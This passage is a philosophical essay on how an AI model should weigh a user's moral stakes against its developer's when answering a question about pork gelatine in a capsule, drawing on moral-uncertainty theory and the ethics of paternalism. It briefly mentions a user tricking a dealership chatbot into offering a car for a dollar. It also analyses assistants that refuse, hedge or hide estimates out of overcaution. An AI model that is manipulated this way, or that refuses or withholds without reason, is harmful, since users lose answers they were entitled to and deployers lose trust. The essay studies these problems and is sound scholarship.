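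The report describes two ways to build such an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user, as a lawyer or personal assistant does, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting good results. Its developer sets the risk attitude or limits it to a narrow range, publishes the tool's track record, and perhaps offers a few versions. The report's model for this is a Charles Schwab guide to investment portfolios. In the guide's hypothetical figures for 1970–2014, a conservative portfolio with 30% in stocks returned 8.1% a year and lost at most 14.0%, while an aggressive one with 80% in stocks returned 10.0% and lost up to 44.4%. Investors choose from a range that experts have set, which includes no portfolio made up entirely of stocks or entirely of bonds.

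An assistant that answers a question about a capsule looks more like a tool, while one that orders the medicine or writes to a pharmacist in the user's name looks more like a representative. The same assistant could do both within a few minutes. But calling it a tool doesn't justify using the developer's stakes. Under the tool model, experts choose the strategy for reaching an outcome, and the portfolios work because every investor wants the same outcome, more money. A menu that ran only from cautious to bold would suit the Muslim user badly. The user wants a mistake about pork treated as 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good, but probably doesn't want that much caution about films. If one setting covered both, an assistant that was 98% sure of a film's running time would decline to give it.

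Rethink Priorities also lists options between these two. An assistant could defer to users unless their attitudes are unreasonable, start from a default that users can partly adjust, or have a fixed attitude for each subject, such as more caution about money than about restaurants. It could also copy the attitudes common in the user's demographic group, but this would work poorly for gelatine because Muslims disagree about it.

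### What developers have to answer for

The report's second paper explains that developers have an interest in limiting what users can set because they may be legally liable. When an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that company policy didn't allow, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. But when a user tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering a car for a dollar, the dealership didn't have to honour the offer. Both cases concerned companies that used a chatbot to serve customers. Rethink Priorities expects the law on AI agents to remain a patchwork for some time.

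Reputation may matter as much. The paper suggests that a disclaimer could have protected Air Canada in law, but disclaimers make customers trust a product less. It also argues that an AI is trustworthy only for particular tasks and users, since what counts as competent depends partly on the user's attitude to risk. It seems to depend on the stakes too, so an assistant that is right about gelatine 93% of the time may deserve the trust of one user but not of another who has more at stake.

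Moral responsibility can fall on a developer even when the law blames someone else. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian under a test driver's supervision. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver. A whistleblower said that Uber had been "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". Rethink Priorities warns developers of AI agents against similarly shifting blame to users by asking them to approve a plan at the last second. Adding "please check with the manufacturer" to every answer could also shift blame to users if the assistant doesn't say how likely it is to be wrong.

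Developers also owe users a duty of care. The report draws its account of this duty from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case behind modern negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care to avoid causing foreseeable injuries. A developer that knows of a risk and takes too few precautions is reckless, and one that should have known but didn't is negligent. The report applies this to risk attitudes and recommends extensive testing before release. The duty also applies to stakes. A developer may be unable to foresee that an inactive ingredient matters to anyone, but once a user has said that pork is forbidden to them, the harm is easy to foresee. Developers may overlook such harms unless someone points them out. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that the AI agent developers it studied paid more attention to risks close to the product's goals, such as unreliability, than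 to broader ones, such as loss of privacy.

### Whether the default should be cautious

If a developer doesn't know its users' risk attitudes, or serves many people with one setting, its assistant will be too cautious for some and too bold for others. Rethink Priorities compares this to choosing between two tuberculosis tests. Kit A gives false alarms to 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of those with the disease, while Kit B gives false alarms to 10% and misses 1%. If 10,000 people take the test and 500 have tuberculosis, Kit A misses 50 cases and raises 95 false alarms, while Kit B misses 5 and raises 950. Kit B is better if a missed case is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

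The report disputes the common view, reflected in Buchak's default for unknown attitudes, that it is better to be too cautious with someone else's risks than too bold. It argues that this view considers the harm of exposing people to losses but ignores the harm of denying them a chance of something better. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client lowers the client's chance of losing money, but also the chance of a large gain, and the client can fairly complain about that. According to the report, anyone who assumes that losses matter more is already assuming a strong kind of risk aversion.

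They therefore don't recommend a cautious default. They say the choice depends on the developer's own risk preferences, because picking a default is itself a gamble. The objection to Buchak is reasonable, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. How bad it is to miss a case of tuberculosis depends on what happens to the patient, not on the manufacturer's attitude to risk. A developer likewise has to choose the default, but most of the harm from a bad one falls on users. They say themselves that the developer must weigh the harm to users of a loss against that of a missed chance, and the developer can ask users about both.

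The developer's responsibility is a better reason for limits on recklessness. Rethink Priorities mentions a car whose owner wants it to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit, which endangers other people, and an investment agent that would put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets. The Muslim user is asking for more care than the developer would take, and the main downside, going without an answer, falls on that user. The developer has more reason to hesitate over the user who is just curious about gelatine and would accept an answer that is 70% likely to be right. If 1,000 such people get one, about 300 of the answers will be wrong, and the developer may have to explain them in public. The developer can reduce that risk by having the assistant state the 70% figure, which would hardly inconvenience the curious user.

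## Moral uncertainty and mixing two estimates of the stakes

A developer that regards pork gelatine as a nuisance could be wrong. Many thoughtful people believe that eating pork is seriously wrong, and a developer that has never studied the question has little reason to be certain they are mistaken. Philosophers call uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about the facts, moral uncertainty. One response to it is to combine the two estimates of the stakes, weighting each by the probability that it is right.

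### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) is a book-length defence of this approach. It starts from a decision-maker who has some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral views. On each view an option has a degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is the average of these values, weighted by credence:

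EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

Here C(T₁) is the credence in the first view and CW₁(A) is how choiceworthy A is if that view is correct. The decision-maker should pick the option with the highest total. This is the usual formula for expected value, with moral views in place of possible states of the world.

One argument for the formula is that the size of a possible wrong seems to matter as well as its probability. If you are 51% sure that an act is slightly better than leaving things alone, and 49% sure that it is gravely wrong, acting on the more likely view looks reckless. Another argument is that moral and factual doubt can be hard to tell apart. Suppose Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken and is unsure whether chickens count as persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is the factual one about what chickens experience or the moral one about what makes something a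 person. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be bizarre if what she should eat depended on which it was. Similarly, the Kuwait ruling that transformation purifies gelatine combines chemistry and religious law, and someone who doubts it may not know which part they doubt.

Catholic theologians argued over a similar question in the dispute about probabilism, but philosophers returned to it only towards the end of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Some philosophers, including Weatherson, Harman and Hedden, think the question has no interesting answer because what people ought to do depends on the moral truth, not on their beliefs about it. Harman argues that if it depended on their beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't help a developer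 who has to choose a rule without knowing which moral view is true.

### The mixture for the capsule

Let w be the developer's credence that the user's L of 99 is correct, and give the remaining 1 − w to the developer's own L of 4. At 93% confidence, answering is worth −6.00 on the first estimate and +0.65 on the second, so

EC(answering) = −6.00w + 0.65(1 − w) = 0.65 − 6.65w.

If abstaining is worth 0, the assistant should stop answering once w exceeds 0.65/6.65, or about 0.098. A developer that is 90% sure the error is minor should therefore still have the assistant do what the user wants. The table gives the confidence threshold for other weights.

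| Weight on the user's stakes (w) | Mixed L | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 8.75 | 0.897 |
| 0.10 | 13.5 | 0.931 |
| 0.25 | 27.75 | 0.965 |
| 0.50 | 51.5 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 |

An even mixture of the two estimates leads to the same decision as the user's estimate across 95% of the range in which the two parties disagree. Unless the weight w on the larger estimate is quite small, mixing the two is close to adopting the larger one.

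This doesn't favour users as such. For the curious user with an L of 0.5, an answer that is 70% likely to be right is worth +0.55 on the user's stakes and −0.50 on the developer's. The assistant should therefore give the answer only if the developer has a credence of at least about 48% in the user's estimate.

Here, w measures credence in a claim about how bad the error would be, not in the user's whole religion. A developer could reject Islam and still think it fairly likely that causing someone to break a deep commitment harms them this much, so 10% is a low bar.

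### Comparing stakes across moral views

The 10% figure assumes that a correct answer is worth the same on both scales. The two values of L don't guarantee this, because each is only a ratio within one view. The user and the developer might instead agree on how bad an error is and disagree about how good a correct answer is, with the user valuing it at 1/99 of the harm of an error and the developer at 1/4. Both ratios stay the same, but one unit on the user's scale is now worth only 4/99 of a unit on the developer's. The assistant should then keep answering until w reaches about 73%.

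MacAskill and colleagues find the same ambiguity between two moral theories. Utilitarians count everyone's gains in wellbeing equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Compared with utilitarians, prioritarians could be showing more concern for the badly off or less for the well off, and their ranking of options is the same either way. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) explains that if an AI agent is trained on a credence-weighted sum, a theory whose values are in "micro-utils" gets undue weight over one whose values are in "utils". A developer can't get the missing scale from a model's outputs either. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) points out that the probability a model assigns to a moral label is not a degree of choiceworthiness. A model could assign a 90% probability to an act being wrong without estimating how wrong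 it is.

One repair is to find something that both views value equally and use it as the common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is certain that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty matters too. That person can naturally treat a unit of welfare as worth the same either way. The capsule case looks similar, since the user presumably cares about health and convenience much as the developer supposes, and also cares about avoiding pork. I think this supports setting the value of a correct answer at 1 on both scales, and therefore the 10% figure over the 73% one. If a correct answer also gives the user religious reassurance, it is worth more on the user's scale and the tipping point falls below 10%. But this method works only where the views overlap, and it offers no obvious way to compare, say, a utilitarian view with a Kantian one.

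MacAskill and colleagues argue that there is a single scale of choiceworthiness for options under rival moral theories. Critics doubt that such a shared scale exists, and ask what evidence could show where a theory's values lie on it.

### Rules that don't need a common scale

For theories that really are incomparable, *Moral Uncertainty* proposes variance voting. This method rescales each theory's scores for the options by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. It then averages the rescaled scores across theories, weighted by credence as before. The aim is to give each theory "equal say" in proportion to its credence.

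With only two options, this rescaling removes the stakes altogether. The user's scores of −6.00 for answering and 0 for abstaining become −1 and +1, and the developer's +0.65 and 0 become +1 and −1. The assistant should therefore stop answering when w passes 50%, whether the user's L is 14 or 14 million. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that a rule this insensitive to stakes gives up too much. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which of them has more at stake in a given choice. That reply is less convincing here, because we can tell without any comparison with the developer that, on the user's own view, a mistake about pork is far worse than a mistake about a film's running time.

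A broader version of variance voting equalises the spread over all conceivable options instead of those in the choice at hand. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject it, partly because nobody can survey all conceivable options. A developer could compromise by using a fixed list of questions. Suppose the list has 100 questions, and both views value answering at +0.65 on 99 of them and differ only on the one about gelatine. Equalising the spread across the whole list puts the tipping point for the gelatine question at about 16%, so the user's view keeps most of its influence on the question where it assigns the highest stakes.

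A simpler rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the view with the highest credence. In the two-way dispute, the choice also changes at 50%, but in general the result depends on how one counts views. Suppose a developer has 40% credence that gelatine is harmless and 20% in each of three religious views that forbid it for different reasons. Under this rule, the developer would treat gelatine as harmless despite thinking it 60% likely to be forbidden. My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be permissible, avoids this problem but also ignores how bad each possible wrong would be. Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory in 2014 but abandoned it in 2022 because following it can lead to a series of choices that every view under consideration ranks below an available alternative.

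The last proposal treats the decision-maker as a parliament. Bostrom (2009) sketched it as a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed it in more detail. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. They bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with minorities. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

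Their example happens to involve pork. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, with credence in four views:

| Moral view | Credence | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters too | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is never permissible | 20% | Linguine or curry |

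Kira's favourite theory permits only the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think expected choiceworthiness and the parliament would both favour the curry, because it isn't seriously wrong under any of her theories, while each alternative is seriously wrong under at least one.

In the capsule case, a parliament has little room for compromise if the only options are answering and abstaining. It is more useful if there is also a slow check that would settle the question but halve the value of a correct answer. The developer's delegates prefer answering at once (+0.65) to checking (+0.5), while the user's much prefer checking (+0.5) to answering (−6.00). If the user's side has 10 of the 100 delegates, the other 90 have no reason to agree to the check in an isolated vote, since they would lose slightly by it. But the minority could offer its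 votes in exchange on a question it cares little about, such as how cautious to be about films. Newberry and Ord allow such trades. They also admit that bundling decisions makes the outcome harder to work out, while separate votes can lead to cycles in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

The slow check changes the tipping points for the other rules too:

| Rule | Stop answering, if the alternative is abstaining | Check first, if a slow check is available |
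|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, correct answers worth the same | 10% | 2% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, errors equally bad | 73% | 36% |
| Variance voting within the choice | 50% | 20% |
| My Favourite Theory | 50% | 50% |
| Parliament without vote trading | 50% | 50% |

For a developer with 25% credence in the user's estimate, the rules in different rows lead to different choices, and philosophers have not agreed on which rule is right. However, a check narrows the disagreement among the rules that consider how much each option matters. It is only 0.15 worse on the developer's side, so a modest credence in the user's view is enough to justify it.

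### When one view treats an error as infinitely bad

Some users might reject any finite L. If swallowing pork is infinitely bad on the user's view, answering has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity whenever w is above zero and the assistant is less than certain. The developer would then have to act on the user's view even if it thought that view almost certainly false. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A large finite L can also cause it. With an L of one million, answering is worth about −70,000 on the user's view, and a credence of 1 in 100,000 in that view is enough to stop the assistant from answering.

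In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but gives 1% credence to the view that lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means infinitely wrong, Doug should let the ten people die, which seems absurd. He could avoid this conclusion by giving the absolutist view zero credence, but on the standard understanding that means being certain that no evidence could ever change his mind, which MacAskill and colleagues think is overconfident.

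Infinite stakes on opposite sides don't cancel out. Suppose a rival religion holds that turning away a sick person's question is infinitely wrong. Answering and abstaining are then both worth minus infinity, and the formula can't rank them. If each option also has some chance of being infinitely right, neither has a defined value, which MacAskill and colleagues say "simply breaks" their rule. Comparing the chances of an infinite wrong could restore a ranking. With equal credence in the two religions, the assistant should answer, because answering goes wrong only 7% of the time while abstaining turns the patient away for certain. It should abstain if credence in the rival is less than 7% of credence in the user's view. But nobody can estimate two tiny credences that precisely, and the decision would ignore every ordinary benefit and harm. Baker regards ignoring finite harms as intolerable.

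Another reply is to put a limit on how bad anything can be. Baker thinks that someone who is unsure about morality can't assume there is one, because some plausible views have no limit. For instance, if total welfare is what matters, each additional suffering person makes things worse by the same amount. A developer could still impose a limit as a matter of policy, but the limit it chose would determine the outcome. A maximum L of 99 puts the tipping point at about 10%, and a maximum of 1,000 puts it at about 0.9%. Limits also produce odd behaviour near the bottom of the scale, where further losses hardly count. An assistant that knew the user had already swallowed several pork capsules might act as though the user had little left to lose.

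The developer could also ignore very small credences, say any below 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to this, including that any cut-off is arbitrary and that the result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose eleven strict schools of thought each have a credence of 0.9% and agree that L is 99. The developer would ignore all of them because each falls below the cut-off, even though their combined credence of 9.9% is just enough to stop the assistant from answering. Small risks also add up over the many decisions a widely used assistant makes.

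MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism is equally a problem for uncertainty about facts, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker examines the candidate solutions and doubts that they carry over. There doesn't seem to be a satisfactory general solution yet, but an assistant may rarely need one, because few users who say "never" can mean that any chance of pork is infinitely bad. Since the source of gelatine is sometimes uncertain, a person who meant that could hardly take any capsule. It may be better to interpret "never" in a way the encyclopedia describes for absolute moral rules. If the total value of saving lives can never exceed 100 and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, no number of lives saved justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%.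 Similarly, a finite L can rule out a capsule that definitely contains pork while allowing a small enough risk of it.

### Two reasons for using the user's stakes

The mixture gives weight to the user's estimate of the stakes because it might be right. A developer might also use that estimate because the user has the authority to decide what risks to take with their own body and conscience, whether or not the estimate is right. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) notes that one's own uncertainty about morality and other people's disagreement with one's conclusions are closely related, yet have led to very different research programmes. A remark in *Moral Uncertainty* shows the difference: you can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. A user whose view loses out in the calculation may therefore have a complaint, while nobody has one on behalf of a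 theory that loses out.

The two reasons lead to different conclusions when the developer's credence in the user's view is close to zero. Suppose it is 0.1%, and the user will never learn what was in the capsule, so there is no distress to count. The expected choiceworthiness of answering is 0.65 − 0.007, or about +0.64, so by that measure the assistant should answer and give the user's view almost no weight. Yet the user asked because they don't want to swallow pork, and they would refuse a 7% risk of it. If that is their decision to make, the developer's low credence in their view is irrelevant.

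The Jehovah's Witness who refuses red cells is a starker case. Refusing the transfusion carries a 10% risk of death, and the patient considers accepting it, say, twice as bad as dying. A developer with 1% credence in that view would count the transfusion as being as bad as 0.02 deaths and the refusal as being as bad as 0.1. Mixing the two estimates therefore favours urging the transfusion by a factor of five, however firmly the patient has decided.

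The user's view can also have weight where the user has no authority. For example, a user who believes that nobody should eat pork might ask an assistant to order lunch for twenty colleagues, several of whom want ham. If the developer has 10% credence that eating pork is seriously wrong for everyone, mixing the two estimates gives the developer some reason to leave out the ham. The user's authority over their own meals does not provide that reason.

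The two reasons also depend on different evidence. If the user comes to accept the Kuwait ruling and says that gelatine no longer bothers them, their authority supports giving the answer. But the developer's credence that eating it is wrong should hardly change, because one person's change of mind is weak evidence about morality. If that credence was 15%, an assistant that went only by the mixture would keep withholding the answer from a user who no longer wanted the protection.

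## Autonomy, paternalism and the limits of deference

A user who has the authority to decide which risks to take doesn't need the developer's agreement. Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of that authority. Mill argued that society may use force or public disapproval to control an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant", though Mill allowed others to argue, plead and try to persuade.

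Mill thinks ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. An outsider has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. A developer that sets L at 4 for everyone who asks about gelatine relies on such a presumption. Mill also thinks letting others constrain people for their own good does more harm than the mistakes they would make if left alone.

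In an example that is almost the reverse of the capsule case, Mill imagines a Muslim majority, sincerely revolted by pork, forbidding everyone in the country to eat it. He argues that the only tenable objection is that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes and self-regarding concerns. This objection doesn't depend on whether pork is really unclean, so it protects a Muslim from a developer who thinks pork is harmless as much as it protects a pork eater from the majority.

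But Mill was writing about compulsion, and an assistant that answers poorly or not at all doesn't compel anyone. The argument for using the user's estimate therefore needs an account of how someone can disregard another person's will without using force.

### Weighing a person's will and obeying it

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, who needs a feeding tube after a stroke. Bob understands the operation and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. His doctor should not operate. Groll then imagines a doctor who reaches this conclusion in the wrong way. She weighs Bob's wishes along with everything else that affects his good, finds that they tip the balance against surgery, and tells him she has decided not to operate because he doesn't want it. Bob could object that the decision was never hers to make.

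In Groll's terms, this doctor treats Bob's will as substantially decisive, meaning that it outweighs the other considerations about his good. She should have treated it as structurally decisive, meaning that it settles the matter and she doesn't need to weigh his good at all. A developer that mixes the two estimates of the stakes resembles this doctor, because it does what a cautious user wants only if it is confident enough in the user's estimate.

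Groll distinguishes demands from claims about what is true. Evidence against a claim weakens anyone's reason to believe it, but a demand can still be binding when meeting it will do no good. An assistant can check and dispute a user's claim that a certain brand contains no pork, but it has no fact to check when the user says that a 7% chance of pork is too high.

This authority doesn't entitle the user to whatever they ask for. Bob can refuse surgery, but he can't necessarily demand it, because the doctor may have reasons for declining that are unrelated to Bob's good. Groll also describes Eleanor, who bans trans fats from her company's canteen for her employees' benefit, though they all object. Her ban is paternalistic, but it wouldn't be if she had imposed it to save money. Likewise, a developer can refuse to spend an hour of computing on one capsule because of the cost, without judging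 how the user weighs the risk.

### Too much care and too little

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will promote the other's welfare, interests, values or good. Withholding information that someone has a right to is one way to interfere. Thoma adds that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs to make.

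The capsule case involves two choices. The user decides whether to swallow the capsule, and the developer has some say over what its assistant will vouch for. The curious user would be content with an answer that is 70% likely to be right. If the assistant declines to vouch for the capsule but says it is about 70% sure, the user is still free to choose. Hiding the estimate for fear that the user will act on it is paternalistic. An assistant that orders medicine for someone has less room to separate the two choices, because each purchase is the user's choice.

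Warnings are easier to defend than restrictions. Mill allows people to press advice on someone who doesn't want it, and he approves of compulsory labels on poisons because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains. But he opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses. A single warning about the source of gelatine is like the label, while refusing to answer until the user promises to see a pharmacist is closer to requiring a certificate. By the fourth repetition, a warning adds no new information, and the user will mostly take it as a sign that the assistant doubts their judgement.

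An assistant can also override a user by taking less care than the user's values require. Suppose it treats the ban on pork as a preference and, when it is 93% confident, simply answers "yes, it's pork-free". Whether this is paternalism depends on the motive. A developer might keep quiet about the gelatine to protect Muslim patients' health, fearing that they will stop taking drugs they need. Its silence would then meet all three of the encyclopedia's conditions. If the developer never thought about gelatine, the last condition fails, and negligence is a better word. Shiffrin, whom Groll quotes, defines paternalism more broadly, so that it is enough to think one knows better than a person about something that person has the authority to decide. By that standard, a developer that considers the objection to pork and dismisses it as silly is paternalistic even if it has no interest in the user's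 welfare.

Too little caution is harder for the user to notice than too much. Someone who gets a refusal can ask elsewhere, but someone who gets an unqualified "yes" doesn't know that anyone has accepted a 7% risk on their behalf. The encyclopedia's entry notes that a lie can, without the victim's knowledge, make an option harder to take. An assistant that believes its answer isn't lying, but the user is equally unable to object.

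### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose the curious user is planning a party and asks whether some marshmallows contain pork gelatine, because three of the guests keep halal. The user's L is 0.5, but the guests' may be 99. Mill holds that liberty does not cover matters that pose a definite risk of damage to another individual. The assistant should therefore set its caution by the guests' own estimate of the stakes, without giving the developer's view of pork any extra weight.

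Mill considers the objection that nobody is isolated, so anything that seriously harms one person also harms that person's family and perhaps society. A user who gives up a drug because it contains gelatine may frighten a spouse and end up in hospital at public expense. Mill would step in only where someone breaches a specific duty, such as supporting their children or paying their debts, and would accept the remaining harm for the sake of freedom. A parent asking about a child's medicine has such a duty. The encyclopedia's entry mentions that the law requires minors to have blood transfusions even if their religious beliefs forbid it. Mill doesn't count offence as harm to others, so a developer can't cite its own distaste for a dietary rule as a reason to intervene.

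### Mistakes of fact

The other limits concern whether a choice is the user's own. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished hard paternalism, which protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices, from soft paternalism, which protects people only from choices that aren't voluntary enough. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism as a basis for criminal law. A factual error can make a choice involuntary. For example, someone who mistakes a shaker of white poison for salt isn't choosing to eat poison.

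A user might refuse a heart drug because they believe all gelatine comes from pigs, when the gelatine in this capsule comes from fish. The assistant should tell the user this, but it should not order the capsule on the assumption that a better-informed user would agree. Mill would seize a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there were no time to warn them, since nobody wants to fall into the river, but an assistant almost always has time to give a warning. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill says that only the person can judge whether their reason for crossing is good enough.

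Facts and values are not always easy to separate. The encyclopedia's entry describes a "weak" paternalist, who corrects people's mistakes about facts but not about values. This paternalist would stop a man from jumping out of a window if the man thinks he will float down, but not if he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. Suppose a user sets L at 99 because they believe God punishes those who eat pork. A developer might call that a factual mistake, like the belief about floating, and then override most religious stakes while claiming to leave values alone.

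One reply uses a test that Arneson draws from Feinberg's account: whether correcting the error would extinguish the desire. Learning that the gelatine comes from fish would remove the user's objection to this capsule. The developer has no comparable correction to offer for a belief about divine punishment, only its own disbelief. The Kuwait ruling on gelatine falls between these two cases. A user who has never heard of it might accept it, so the assistant could mention it and let the user decide whether to follow it. Grill's *Respect for what?* proposes respecting both people's choices and their preferences, giving some priority to informed and coherent preferences. This gives the assistant a good reason to inform the user, but only a weak reason to act on a preference the user has never expressed.

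Arneson rejects the larger claim that a voluntary choice always overrides a person's good. In one example, hikers enter the woods in hunting season without bright clothing. They know the danger, their insurance covers any injury, and a hunter who shot one would feel no guilt. Arneson still favours a law requiring red clothing. Because some interference hardly affects a person's control over their life and can protect an enormous good, Arneson considers it fanatical to treat the right to choose as absolute. I find this persuasive against absolutism, but it does little to support overriding the user in the capsule case. By the developer's own account, doing so only saves the user some inconvenience, and it intrudes on something central to their life. The transfusion case is harder because both the possible benefit and the intrusion are very large.

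### Doubtful competence

Groll contrasts Bob with Carl, who also needs a feeding tube and refuses it. Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, so somebody else has to decide for him. His wishes still matter as part of his good, because forcing surgery on him may do more harm than the tube does good, and because having some control over one's life can be good even for a person who isn't medically competent. So if a user turns out not to be competent, the developer's stakes don't automatically determine how cautious the assistant should be. The assistant has to consider what is good for that user. Anything the user said earlier, while competent, also carries great weight. For example, if a delirious patient explained last month that they never eat pork, that still counts as an instruction.

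*Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1986) is the best-known defence of a sliding scale, on which the bar for competence rises with the harm a choice could do. On this view, a mildly confused patient may be competent to choose lunch but not to refuse a life-saving operation. Feinberg's standard is similar in that, according to Arneson, it requires a choice to be more voluntary the larger and more irreversible the possible harm is. The reasoning is that wherever the bar is set, some people who can decide for themselves will be overridden and some who can't will be left to decide alone, and the second mistake is worse when they stand to lose more.

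Mark Wicclair objected that a dangerous decision need not be difficult to understand. Most adults can understand a choice between losing a leg and probably dying of gangrene. The sliding scale also implies that a patient can be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, even though both answers require understanding the same facts. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, classify decisions by the information a person must understand and appreciate, which also suggests applying the same standard to both answers. Defenders of the sliding scale can accept this asymmetry by arguing that the standard exists to protect patients as well as to measure their abilities. A compromise is to keep the standard fixed but require clearer evidence that the patient meets it when more is at stake.

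### Scruples and pressure

Scrupulosity is a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that torments a person with the fear of having sinned or done wrong. A user with this condition might ask about the same capsule twelve times. Suppose the manufacturer has confirmed in writing that the gelatine comes from fish, leaving perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of pork. For someone with an L of 99, relying on the answer is now worth 0.9999 − 0.0001 × 99, or about +0.99. If the user still can't accept it, they are behaving as though L were above 9,999.

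Feinberg's theory offers a reason not to defer to such a demand. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of course notes, lists neurosis, along with misinformation and clouded judgement, among the things he thought could make conduct non-voluntary. But a developer who finds dietary laws excessive may see neurosis in ordinary devotion. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own evaluative outlook from those mistaken only by an outside standard. The user's imam may have said that one check is enough, or the user may happily run larger risks in restaurants, or wish they could stop asking. Any of these would be evidence from within the user's outlook, whereas most people's indifference to gelatine is only an outside standard.

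Extra caution may also make things worse. Clinicians who treat the disorder generally discourage repeated reassurance because the relief is brief and the doubt returns. The assistant could answer carefully once, explain if asked again that another check would add nothing, and suggest talking to a clinician or religious adviser the user trusts. It shouldn't diagnose anyone from a single anxious message, because telling a devout person that their faith is an illness is a worse mistake than checking a capsule twice.

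Pressure from other people raises a similar doubt. Suppose a woman has no objection to gelatine, but her husband forbids it and inspects her medicine. Feinberg counted coercion and duress among the things that make a choice less voluntary, so the assistant shouldn't treat the husband's rule as her own value. But most people get their values from family and teachers, and Mill argues that if people may do something, others may advise them to do it. He hesitates only over those who profit from what they urge, such as the keepers of gambling houses. Advice becomes duress when a threat backs it. However, if her husband would throw her out for taking a pork capsule, a wrong answer would be disastrous for her whatever she thinks of pork. The assistant should therefore be as careful about the facts as if she shared the rule, and should also tell her where she could get help.

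### Whose stakes trigger a check

An assistant can't test every user for confusion, illness and duress. The sliding scale implies that it should check more carefully when the possible harm is greater, but the user and the developer may disagree about which choice is harmful. A developer who fears a death would require proof of competence from a Jehovah's Witness who refuses red cells, but not from one who accepts them. For a Witness who believes that red cells are forbidden, accepting them is the more harmful choice, so that is the choice that should require proof. A developer could promise to respect every competent decision and still override the ones it dislikes by doubting the user's competence.

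The choice can be written in the same form as the confidence threshold. Let q be the probability that the user is competent, H the cost of deferring to a user who isn't, and D the cost of overriding one who is. Deferring is at least as good when qD ≥ (1 − q)H, which gives

q ≥ H/(H + D).

If the developer considers H to be 19 times as large as D, it will require 95% confidence in the user's competence before the assistant defers. A user who considers the two errors equally bad would require only 50%. An assistant that is 90% sure would therefore override the user under the developer's threshold but defer under the user's. The developer's estimate of the stakes then determines the outcome, even though the developer had agreed to go by the user's estimate.

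Choosing a risk that seems unreasonable is not strong evidence that a user is incompetent. According to the course notes, Feinberg would presume a choice non-voluntary if the risk was unreasonable enough. But in *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) also remarks that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people find unreasonable, and he concludes that one unreasonable desire is hardly strong evidence of general irrationality. The evidence is weaker still if the desire looks unreasonable only on the developer's values.

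To address Wicclair's complaint about asymmetry, the assistant could use the larger of the two parties' estimates of the harm to decide whether to check the user's understanding, and then ask the same questions whichever answer the user has given. The larger estimate couldn't settle whether to urge the transfusion, but it is better suited to deciding whether to check, because a check favours neither outcome. The questions should test whether the user understands what the operation involves and what may happen without it, not whether they agree with the surgeon. The developer's estimate would then affect how many questions a user has to answer, but not what happens to a user who understands the decision.

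Such a check is rarely needed in the capsule case. If a confused user mistakenly insists on 99% certainty, the loss is the 0.65 that an answer would have been worth on the developer's scale, unless the user can't safely miss the medicine.

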